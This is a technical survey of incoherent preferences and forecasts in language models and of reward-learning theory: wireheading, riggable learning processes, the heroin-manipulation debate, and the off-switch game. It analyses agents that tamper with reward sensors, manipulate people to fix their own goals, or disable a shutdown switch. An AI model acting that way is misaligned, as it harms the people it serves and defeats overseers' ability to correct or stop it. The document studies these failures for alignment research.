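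Giving models a record of their earlier choices made them less consistent. When shown their ten most recent choices, 12 models passed the weak test in an average of 11 conditions instead of 23, and the mixture test in 17 instead of 26. Question order also affected some results, and one version of Llama 2 passed the mixture test in all 30 conditions with one order and in none with another. A judge that grades many pairs in one conversation could have these problems too, although this experiment used gambles, not answers. Song and colleagues published the experiment in July 2026, but most of the models they tested were older. They left out commercial systems because they could not get reliable probabilities from them.

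### Framing effects in models' decisions

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of wording in *Framing Matters*. They collected about 24,000 decisions from moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They reframed each one while trying to keep the facts the same, and separately measured the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. The table gives the range of results across three small models from 2024.

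| What the reframing changed | Decisions that changed after reframing | Decisions that changed after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Which values the story emphasised | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Whether consequences seemed near or distant | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| How vividly it described an option | 9–17% | 11–19% |

The 28.6% average over all reframings combines quite different effects. Vivid language changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Emphasising values had a large effect, partly because it changed the content. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a reader could reasonably take for a different post. Hwang and colleagues also designed each reframing to favour the option the model had originally rejected. The paraphrase results are better evidence of incoherence, since nothing in a paraphrase should favour either option.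 Some of those changes may still be random, because the researchers took the majority of several sampled answers.

### Order effects as indifference

Some of this inconsistency may be harmless. A judge that must choose between two equally good answers has to break the tie somehow, and it can do so by picking whichever comes first. Swapping the answers then reverses the verdict, but each answer wins once across the two orders, which correctly records a tie.

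Breaking ties this way can produce cycles. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, but the judge can detect only the larger difference between A and C. If B comes before A, and C before B, the judge picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. Averaging over both orders turns the two close verdicts into ties and removes the cycle.

GPT-3.5-Turbo fits this account fairly well. When Xu and colleagues averaged its verdicts over both orders, many were near 0.5. It also cycled roughly as often as coin flips would, as expected of a judge with almost no preference. GPT-4-Turbo fits less well. It usually kept a clear preference after averaging, and some of its cycles involved three verdicts that all stayed the same when the answers swapped places, which tie-breaking by position cannot explain.

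When Xu and colleagues let judges declare ties, which should remove the need for such a rule, both the order effect and the number of cycles increased. Either the judges did not declare ties when they were indifferent, or the order also affected comparisons that were not close. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering weakened the order effects but increased the number of cycles.

The strength of an order effect can also depend on the wording around it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a small Gemma 4 model pairs of documents with conflicting recommendations. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test, but the effect was about five times as strong in some versions as in others. The study used only 13 word pairs and did not involve judging answers, but it suggests that a correction for order measured with one prompt may not work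 with another.

### Cycles as a mixture of consistent orderings

A model's choices could also form cycles because it draws on several consistent orderings, as a group of voters does in the Condorcet paradox. Language models might do this because they learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models repeatedly chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

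Chawla and colleagues began with the simplest alternative, in which each item has one fixed score and the model adds independent random noise before choosing. If the noise always has the same distribution, whatever its shape, such choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The models violated that condition by more than chance would explain in nearly every case, and in every case when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

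They then fitted a mixture. For each choice, the model uses ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise follows a Bradley–Terry rule with that ordering's scores $\theta_k$:

$$P_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

In most cases, the mixture predicted choices between held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. For the moral dilemmas, one ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, while Qwen 3.6 35B's required about three. Both models date from 2026, so this is some of the more current evidence on inconsistent choices. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B was 4.9 orderings, but the fit allowed at most five and became unreliable at that number in simulations.

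In the moral dilemmas, a single ordering can hide conflicting preferences. In existing data from people, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B's preferences resemble only the first component. A reward model that gave each person in the dilemmas one score would have to blend both components.

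However, a model with several orderings does not necessarily have several sets of values. Cities have one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models needed more than one ordering for them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and the same mathematics fits this confusion and a conflict of values equally well.

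The evidence for the orderings is also indirect. The researchers acknowledge that correlated noise could produce similar patterns and that they have no independent confirmation that the components exist inside the models. Ruling out a single ordering with uniform noise doesn't establish a mixture, because Navarro-Martinez and colleagues show that someone with stable values can violate strong stochastic transitivity if some comparisons are noisier than others.

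Song and colleagues provide a separate check with the mixture-of-rankings test, which choices drawn from any mixture of consistent orderings must pass. Most of the models they tested passed in most conditions, but Gemma 3 27B passed in only five or six of the 30, so such a mixture can't explain its choices between gambles.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

A system that learns what people want needs probabilities as well as preferences, and its probabilities can be incoherent too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure this incoherence by calculating the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting at a model's stated probabilities.

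Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for event $i$, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if that event happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it does not. The trader stakes $b_i$ on each event, with a negative number for a bet against it. The guaranteed profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The trader chooses bets that maximise its worst-case profit, with total stakes of at most 1. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds these bets exactly. The maximum worst-case profit is zero if and only if the probabilities are coherent, and it can be calculated without knowing the outcome.

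In one of their examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the combined range, although the parts add up to only 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole. The payouts always cancel, which leaves a profit of about 0.011. This number also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence, because raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 is the smallest set of changes that makes them agree.

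Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each of the 14 events these ranges can form, using a separate session for each event. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. The models included GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, making this the most current test of incoherence described so far.

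GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. Making its forecasts coherent would require moving at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

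The causes of incoherence were studied only in GPT-OSS-120B. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Its forecasts were less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the user added irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". In the worst cases, such remarks multiplied the guaranteed profit by about ten. Adding a real news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent, although it gave the model more information.

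Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence. In the experiment on gambles, by contrast, a record of past choices made models less consistent. The two experiments used different tasks and models, but the forecasting model could also work out 14 related probabilities together before giving any of them, whereas the models choosing gambles could only look back at choices they had already made. Much of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's separate answers may therefore come from answering each question in isolation rather than from an inability to give coherent answers. A learner that asked a model each question about a user's values in a new session would be using the method that gave less coherent answers here.

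### Coherence when a model updates

Forecasts that agree with one another today can still break conservation of expected evidence, which requires today's probability to equal the average probability the model expects to hold after its next observation. The largest loss a trader could guarantee depends on the gap between the two, $D$. For most models, $D$ is hard to estimate reliably, because each simulated observation requires a complete update. Reason and colleagues therefore developed a more practical measure, the incoherence ratio.

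To calculate the ratio, they draw an imaginary observation from the model's own predictions, update the model on it and record the new prediction. They repeat this many times. The ratio is the squared distance between the current prediction and the average updated prediction, divided by the average squared distance of the updated predictions from their own average. A coherent model scores zero. A score of 1 means the predictable part of the change is as large as the part that depends on the observation.

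In the earlier example, a learner at 0.5 expects to move to 0.9 or 0.4 with equal chance. The predictable shift is 0.15, and each possible result lies 0.25 from the average of 0.65, so the ratio is $0.15^2/0.25^2$, or 0.36. This ratio is different from the guaranteed loss, which for this learner is at most about 13% of its wealth.

Exact Bayesian methods scored about zero on real datasets, as they should. Two popular methods based on decision trees, BART and CatBoost, had median ratios of 0.71 and 0.90 on problems that involve predicting a number. More accurate methods were not always more coherent. A neural network called TabPFN gave the best predictions on seven of eight datasets, but on all five that involved sorting items into categories, its ratio was at least ten times that of a generally less accurate approximation to Bayes' rule.

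Reason and colleagues then tested whether the incoherence affected decisions about which data to collect next. They used two formulas for the value of new data, which always agree if a model is coherent. For eight approximate models, the formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. Models with higher ratios had more distorted estimates of the value of new data. But how much harm a disagreement did depended on the model's accuracy, not its incoherence. This matters to reward learning because some systems use their uncertainty to decide which comparisons to show people.

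None of these experiments tested a language model, but Reason and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes, which found that language models violate conservation of expected evidence when they learn from examples in a prompt. A value learner built on such a model might therefore lack a property that theorems about steering rely on. The size of the violation would depend on the question and on the evidence the learner expected to see.

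## When an agent can steer the reward function it is learning

An agent that maximises a reward signal can take an unwelcome shortcut by seizing control of the signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately capable program tries to win, but a much more capable one alters its sensors so that they always report 1, a behaviour researchers call wireheading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the problem for general-purpose AI agents. Reinforcement learning theory places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores the reward values is part of the world such an agent can act on.

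Everitt and Hutter show that an agent can still have an incentive to tamper with its reward under value learning, where it treats reward only as evidence about what people want. Such an agent should gain nothing from a high reward in itself, but it can fake evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy.

### One signal, two predictions

In this model, the agent takes one action, reaches a state $s$ and observes one reward $r$. A person has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every state, and intends to send the reward $u(s)$. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors, so the agent may observe a reward different from $u(s)$.

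The agent can predict the reward $r$ in two ways. It can forecast what it will observe, $B(r\mid s)$, taking any tampering into account. It can also use its beliefs about the person. It gives each candidate utility function $u$ a probability $C(u)$, then adds up the probabilities of the candidates with $u(s)=r$ to get $C(r\mid s)$, the probability that the person means to send $r$. When the agent receives a reward $r$, it assumes the person meant to send it and discards every candidate with $u(s)\neq r$.

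Suppose the chess program considers two candidate reward functions. A loss is worth −1 under the first, which has probability 2/3, and 1 under the second, which has probability 1/3. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Given the program's current beliefs, a loss has an expected value of −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral position. But it could also lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. It would then be sure to observe a reward of 1 for a loss, which is consistent only with the second candidate. The program can therefore predict that it will become certain of the second candidate, under which losing is the best possible result.

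An agent that judges states by the beliefs it will hold afterwards gives $s$ the value

$$V(s)=\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

Every candidate that remains after the update gives the state a value of $r$, so the inner sum is $r$, and $V(s)$ is the reward the agent expects to observe. The value learner therefore behaves just like the agent that wanted reward for its own sake.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to forbid some actions. The agent may take an action only if $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward, in every state the action could lead to. To see why this works, take a single reward. By Bayes' rule, observing it multiplies the probability of $u$ by the factor

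$$\frac{C(u\mid s,r)}{C(u)}=\frac{C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}.$$

To find the average factor it should expect, the agent weights each one by its forecast $B(r\mid s)$. Under the rule, this weight equals the denominator and cancels it, which leaves $C(r\mid s,u)$. Added up over all rewards, these probabilities come to 1, so the average factor is 1. The average of the agent's later beliefs about $u$ therefore equals its present belief, which is conservation of expected evidence. With this result, the value of a state reduces to

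$$V(s)=\sum_u C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer enters the agent's calculation of value, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting it. In the chess example, the program is not allowed to lose with its sensor fixed at 1, because it would predict a reward of 1 with certainty, while its beliefs about the person give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Losing with a working sensor is worth −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the program no longer loses on purpose. It can still learn from the rewards it sees, but it can't expect, before acting, that they will favour one candidate reward function.

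Everitt and Hutter leave open how much harm an approximate match between the two predictions would do. For a single action, the same algebra gives an answer. The extra value the agent can gain by steering its beliefs in state $s$ is

$$\sum_r \big[B(r\mid s)-C(r\mid s)\big]\,r,$$

the average reward it predicts minus the average reward implied by its beliefs about the person. For the deliberate loss with a fixed sensor, this is $1-(-1/3)$, or 4/3. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the two predictions never differ by more than 0.05 on the probability of any event, the gain is at most 0.1. A small mismatch therefore creates only a small incentive. But an agent that can choose among many states will look for those where the mismatch pays best, so good agreement on average offers little protection.

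Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining a situation with a working or corrupted sensor. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose the sensor that reported the highest reward. The restricted agent worked out its $C(u)$ from two states that the designers knew to be uncorrupted. Under most settings, the rule then limited it to states with working sensors.

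The guarantee covers only one action and one reward, and it requires the designer to supply beliefs about the person that match the agent's forecasts whenever the sensors work. It removes the motive for tampering but doesn't rule out every corrupted sensor. For example, in the neutral chess position, where both candidates give 0, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test.

A simpler design would have the agent maximise utility according to its current beliefs and ignore what it might learn later. Everitt and Hutter reject this design for agents that act more than once, because such an agent would expect to pursue a different utility function after learning more, and so would have a reason to stop itself from learning.

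The algebra still holds when $r$ is something other than a reward, such as a person's recommendation or a choice between two answers. $B$ is then the agent's forecast of what the person will say, and $C$ is what the person should say if the agent's account of people's values is right.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues treat longer interactions. A history $h$ is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and a learning process is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for reward functions, $P(R\mid h)$. Averaging the candidate reward functions by these probabilities gives the agent's expected reward function after that history:

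$$e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R.$$

The process is unriggable if, from every point in the interaction, the average of $e(h)$ over possible futures is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid \pi)\,e(h)\ \text{ does not depend on } \pi.$$

Otherwise it is riggable. Unriggability is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions, with the added demand that it hold for every policy.

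A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$ that the agent is in. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment that is:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends can illustrate all of these properties. The child follows the same rule in every row below, and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

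| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Property |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

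In the first row, the right career is a fact about the family, and either parent can reveal it. The second row looks similar because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, but here the right career isn't settled before the child asks. In some families, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child's career depended only on the environment, the rule would require "banker" to be right in such a family, because a child who asks the mother becomes certain of it. The rule would also require "doctor" to be right, because a child who asks the father becomes certain of that. No single fact about the family can satisfy both requirements.

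Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct a larger set of environments and an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behaviour. The construction can produce strange goals. When they apply it to the second row, the goal in the family where both parents say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which nobody in the story recommended. The equivalence is useful in proofs, but it doesn't show that an unriggable learner has learned what anyone wants.

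### Losing reward under every candidate

Riggable learning can make an agent choose an action that is worse by every goal it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under either career. A child who asks the mother becomes a banker and receives 10 − 1 = 9, while a child who asks the father becomes a doctor and receives 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though the banker's and the doctor's reward functions both give that choice 1 unit less than asking the father.

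Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent's best policy to make this sacrifice. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others while preserving weighted averages, so the structure of the learning process stays the same.

The idea of the proof fits in a small table. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, $a$ and $a'$, lead to different expected reward functions. Call these $R_1$ and $R_2$, and relabel them so that they pay as follows:

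| | Payoff after $a$ | Payoff after $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$, which the agent learns after $a$ | 1 | 2 |
| $R_2$, which the agent learns after $a'$ | −1 | 0 |

Both reward functions give 1 more after $a'$ than after $a$. But if the agent takes $a$, $R_1$ will apply and it will receive 1, whereas if it takes $a'$, $R_2$ will apply and it will receive 0. It therefore takes $a$, which is worse under both reward functions. This cannot happen in an unriggable process, because both actions lead to the same expected reward function. If $a'$ were better under every candidate, it would also be better under their average, and the agent would take it.

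The loss resembles a Dutch book, except that the agent falls short under every candidate goal instead of losing money. The theorem shows that a riggable process does not by itself prevent this loss, so whether a riggable agent suffers it depends on the particular rewards. With the original payoffs and no penalty, for example, the child who asks the mother sacrifices nothing.

### Learning what would have been said

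Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change what the envelope contained. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write its own goal. A third instruction refers to what someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing from its own message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

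To apply this generally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$. The correct reward function in each environment is the one that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h).$$

The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the agent cannot change what would have happened. It still has to estimate this, and can gather evidence about it.

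The difficulty then lies in choosing the default. If the default is for the child to ask the mother, her answer is correct by definition, even if she is careless and the father has thought hard about the question. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle much more in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent".

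### The agent that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a grid of 12 squares to see these effects in learned behaviour. Money is one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each step. The agent adopts the first career that a parent names. Unlike the child in the original example, it can also skip the question, and its goal is then an even mixture of the two reward functions.

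The standard agent learned under this rule. The counterfactual agent learned under the modified process. Its default policy was to walk to the mother, so its correct goal was always the one she would name. Both agents learned by trial and error over 1,000 runs for each set-up. The table gives the value each agent could reach with its best policy. In the last two columns, both agents are evaluated by the mother's answer.

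| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own account | True value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

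In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but the rule changes its goal only when it hears her. It therefore walks to her and back without learning anything new. Going straight to the money would save four steps under either reward function, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

The second row is more worrying. Both parents would say "doctor", so the answer doesn't depend on whom the agent asks, but the agent can still influence its goal by not asking. If it asks, it must pursue the stethoscope, which is worth little. If it doesn't, its goal remains half banker and half doctor, and by that goal, taking the money scores 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). By the doctor goal, which it knows it would have learned by asking, taking the money scores −0.1, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

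The parents in this example agree and always give the same answer, but the agent can still exploit the learning rule because the rule doesn't let it use what it already knows about their answers.

The gridworld results follow from the rules by arithmetic, so they don't show how often real systems behave this way. They show that an agent can learn this behaviour through trial and error alone if training scores the whole episode by the reward function learned at its end. InstructGPT's training did not use this kind of scoring.

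### Manipulation without rigging

In the third row, the process is unriggable, but the standard agent still does badly. It asks the father because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree, it ends up with the wrong goal. That goal is wrong because the designers decided that the mother's answer counts. If the default had been to ask the father, the same behaviour would have been correct.

Armstrong and colleagues give a clearer example of manipulation. A coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has a one-half chance whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent can get the reward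 by losing, which is much easier against an opponent who is trying to win, so it makes the swap.

Unriggability prevents an agent from changing the average goal it learns, but the agent can still arrange to have each goal in the circumstances where that goal is easiest to satisfy. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a student who gets a teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late deadlines for hard ones. The overall share of early deadlines doesn't change, but the student has less work to do under pressure.

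Unriggability also does not ensure that the agent learns the right thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the puzzle of two guards, one honest and one who always lies. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and believes the reply, its learning is unriggable, but it may well have believed the liar. Working out which guard is honest and then accepting that guard's answer sounds better, but makes the learning riggable. If death is easier to provide and the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake", it can avoid ever becoming certain which guard is honest, or it can take control of the guard.

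A reader's critique published with the companion piece gives the example of an agent whose reward function is permanently fixed as the amount its human teacher smiles. The learning process is perfectly unriggable because there is nothing left to learn, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. Protecting the learning process from rigging therefore does not protect people if the reward function measures something about them that the agent can manipulate.

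### When prediction and interpretation differ

In the story of the banker and the doctor, the parents' disagreement creates the opportunity for rigging. But inconsistent people don't necessarily make a learner riggable, and an exchange about a harder case shows why.

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games would both give a machine reason to manipulate people. A machine that can predict and control human behaviour can get people to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. One of his examples is a machine that forces heroin on someone, who then asks for more.

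The researcher Jessica Taylor replied with numbers. Suppose a machine gives a 40% probability to the hypothesis that a person likes heroin. If so, receiving it is worth 5 to the person, and if not, it is worth −5. Not receiving it is worth 0. The machine assumes that whatever happens, the person will afterwards say what they like and be right 80% of the time. By this model, the person will say yes with probability

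$$0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.2=0.44.$$

A yes would raise the probability that the person likes heroin to $0.32/0.44$, or about 73%, and a no would lower it to about 14%. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 40%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Giving the heroin has an expected value of $0.4\times5-0.6\times5=-1$, so the machine doesn't give it.

Suppose the machine forecasts behaviour with a second, more accurate model, which correctly predicts that anyone who receives heroin will say they like it. If the machine still uses the first model to interpret the answer, it can predict that the person will say yes and that it will then be 73% confident that the person likes heroin. Under that later belief, the heroin is worth about 2.3, so the machine gives it.

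A further change, having the machine use the accurate model for both purposes, removes the problem. That model predicts that people will say yes after heroin whether they like it or not, so a yes is no evidence that they like it.

| Forecast of the answer after heroin | Belief that the person likes it, after a yes | Average belief expected afterwards | Value of giving heroin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes with probability 0.44, from the model that also interprets the answer | 73% | 40% | −1 |
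| Certain yes, from a separate model | 73% | 73% | 2.3 |
| Certain yes, from the model that also interprets the answer | 40% | 40% | −1 |

In every row, the person would refuse heroin beforehand and ask for it afterwards. The machine has a reason to exploit this inconsistency only in the middle row. Even a partial mismatch between the machine's forecast and the interpreting model is enough. With these numbers, the machine gives heroin once it forecasts a yes with a probability above about 61%, whereas the interpreting model implies a probability of 44%.

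This is the gap between $B$ and $C$ again. A learner that models people's inconsistency correctly, and uses the same model to predict and interpret their answers, cannot expect to gain by exploiting that inconsistency. If it accounts for labelers' bias toward the first answer, it will give less weight to their choosing that answer, so changing the order won't shift its expected conclusion.

Consistent preferences don't guarantee safety either. In another of Shah's examples in the Alignment Newsletter, Alice prefers apples to bananas. A robot uses an update rule under which it infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. The robot finds apples easier to pick up, so it throws away the bananas, Alice eats an apple, and the robot infers that she likes apples. This conclusion is correct, but the robot would have made sure of reaching it whatever Alice liked. The update rule counts her eating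 the apple as a free choice, even though the robot knows it removed the alternative.

### How the two models come apart

Taylor considered the two-model design odd and did not think anyone had proposed it as a good way to learn human values. Paul Christiano, lead author of the backflip experiment, agreed in the same discussion. The usual Bayesian approach uses a single model, in which a person's values exist before the machine acts and help cause what the person says. Under that assumption, he wrote, "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior." Even a badly wrong model would not produce it. A machine that takes a coerced statement at face value must not recognize that its own actions caused the statement, so it has no reason to coerce anyone. Christiano thought rigging could arise only if designers wrote the update rule by hand or if their model let the machine's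 actions cause the person's values.

Yet many practical systems resemble the first of these exceptions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is a noisy report of fixed scores, whatever led the labeler to make it. A separate policy learns from experience which answers score well. The training procedure doesn't require the policy's implicit forecast of labelers' behaviour to match the reward model's assumptions. Shah wrote in 2020 that this sort of problem could arise in most reward-learning systems of the time if they had powerful enough optimizers. The problem would also require online learning and some reward for affecting what the system learns.

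The gap may also widen as systems improve. Developers can test a forecast of what people will say against what people actually say, so training can keep correcting it. They can't test the interpretation this way, because behaviour alone doesn't separate people's values from their errors. Taylor touched on this when she asked Armstrong whether he was concerned that the machine's first model would predict badly and that something else would replace it over time. If a better model replaces only the forecasts, the result is the middle row of the table.

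### Armstrong and Shah on where the fault lies

Armstrong did not accept Taylor's reconstruction of his argument. In Armstrong's version, the machine doesn't need two conflicting models. Suppose it models people as always acting on their preferences, and has information that they refuse heroin when asked but demand more once someone has forced it on them. It can explain both behaviors by inferring that people prefer to go without heroin unless someone forces it on them, in which case they like it. This inference accounts consistently for everything people do, and a machine that makes it will force heroin on them if that is the easier way to satisfy the preference.

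*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* develops the point by arguing that observations don't determine preferences without an assumption that connects the two, called a bridging law. One such law is that people know their own reward function and act on it, with some noise. This is false of real people, and a machine that relies on it may regard giving them heroin as the best way to serve them. On this view, telling a machine to start with a prior over preferences and update it settles very little, because nearly all of the problem is specifying the update. Only people who already have a better idea of human preferences would call the machine's behaviour rigging, since no part of it deceives another and it isn't biasing anything by its own standard.

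Shah's reply distinguishes two designs. In one, an estimator infers the reward function by a fixed update rule, and a controller learns to maximise whatever the estimator concludes. He agrees that this controller's best policy is to rig the estimator. Developers have trained the controller but not the estimator, and the controller learns things about the world that the estimator doesn't know. In the other design, an assistance game, a single unknown reward function stays fixed for the whole episode, and the policy maximises expected reward under the prior, not under whatever the machine will later conclude. The best policy must then conserve expected evidence, so it can never include rigging.

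Shah doesn't claim that this makes the machine safe. If the game wrongly assumes that people are noisily rational, the machine might give someone heroin as a test, hear that they love it, and supply more. It would have badly misjudged what the person wants, but it would not have given the first dose to cause that mistake.

Both arguments hold because they concern different faults. Shah's applies to the middle row of the heroin table, where combining prediction and interpretation in one model removes the fault. Armstrong's machine already uses a single model. Its expected later beliefs equal its present ones, so it satisfies conservation of expected evidence, but it still forces heroin on people. Shah would call this a wrong prior, and he says in the newsletter that bad things can happen if the prior or the update rule is wrong. Armstrong objects that almost any prior designers could write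 down today would be wrong in this way.

Rigging makes the machine's forecast of what people will say differ from the forecast implied by its beliefs about their values, and developers can look for this mismatch without knowing what people truly value. A wrong bridging law need not cause one, so a coherent learner can pass the check and still pursue the wrong thing. Developers would need some independent knowledge of how people err to find the mistake. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah agreed that behaviour alone can't supply this knowledge, and said that a system that learns to match human behaviour with no further assumptions gets "nonsense".

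Shah's guarantee also depends on values staying fixed within an episode. He allows that a person's real values might change from not wanting heroin to wanting it, and the policy would then no longer be the best one for the real world. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption and models people whose preferences change, partly because of what the AI does. It compares eight definitions of what an aligned system should do. Each either permits influence that people would not want or makes the system too cautious.

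## Deference and shutdown guarantees when human choices are inconsistent

Assistance games are meant to provide a second protection besides the absence of rigging. A machine that knows it may be wrong about what a person wants has a reason to let the person stop it, because being stopped is evidence that it was wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as a theorem. The theorem assumes that people's choices follow from a single set of values, but real people's choices often don't.

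### The off-switch game

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth $u$ to a person. The person knows $u$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its value. The robot can act without waiting for the person, which yields $u$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to decide. If the person allows the action, it yields $u$. If the person switches the robot off, the result is 0.

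A rational person allows the action whenever $u$ is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the robot compares

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0).$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. The inequality holds because $\max(u,0)$ is never less than $u$ or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of $u$ or 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, asking is strictly better.

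Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth $0.8\times10-0.2\times5=7$. Waiting is worth $0.8\times10=8$, because the person blocks the action when it is bad. The difference of 1 is the value of the person's knowledge to the robot.

That advantage depends on the link between the person's decision and $u$. If lightning hit the off switch with some fixed probability, waiting would yield only a fraction of 7, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The advantage also depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gains nothing by asking a rational person, and loses by asking anyone who might say no by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer, and give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking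 to preschool.

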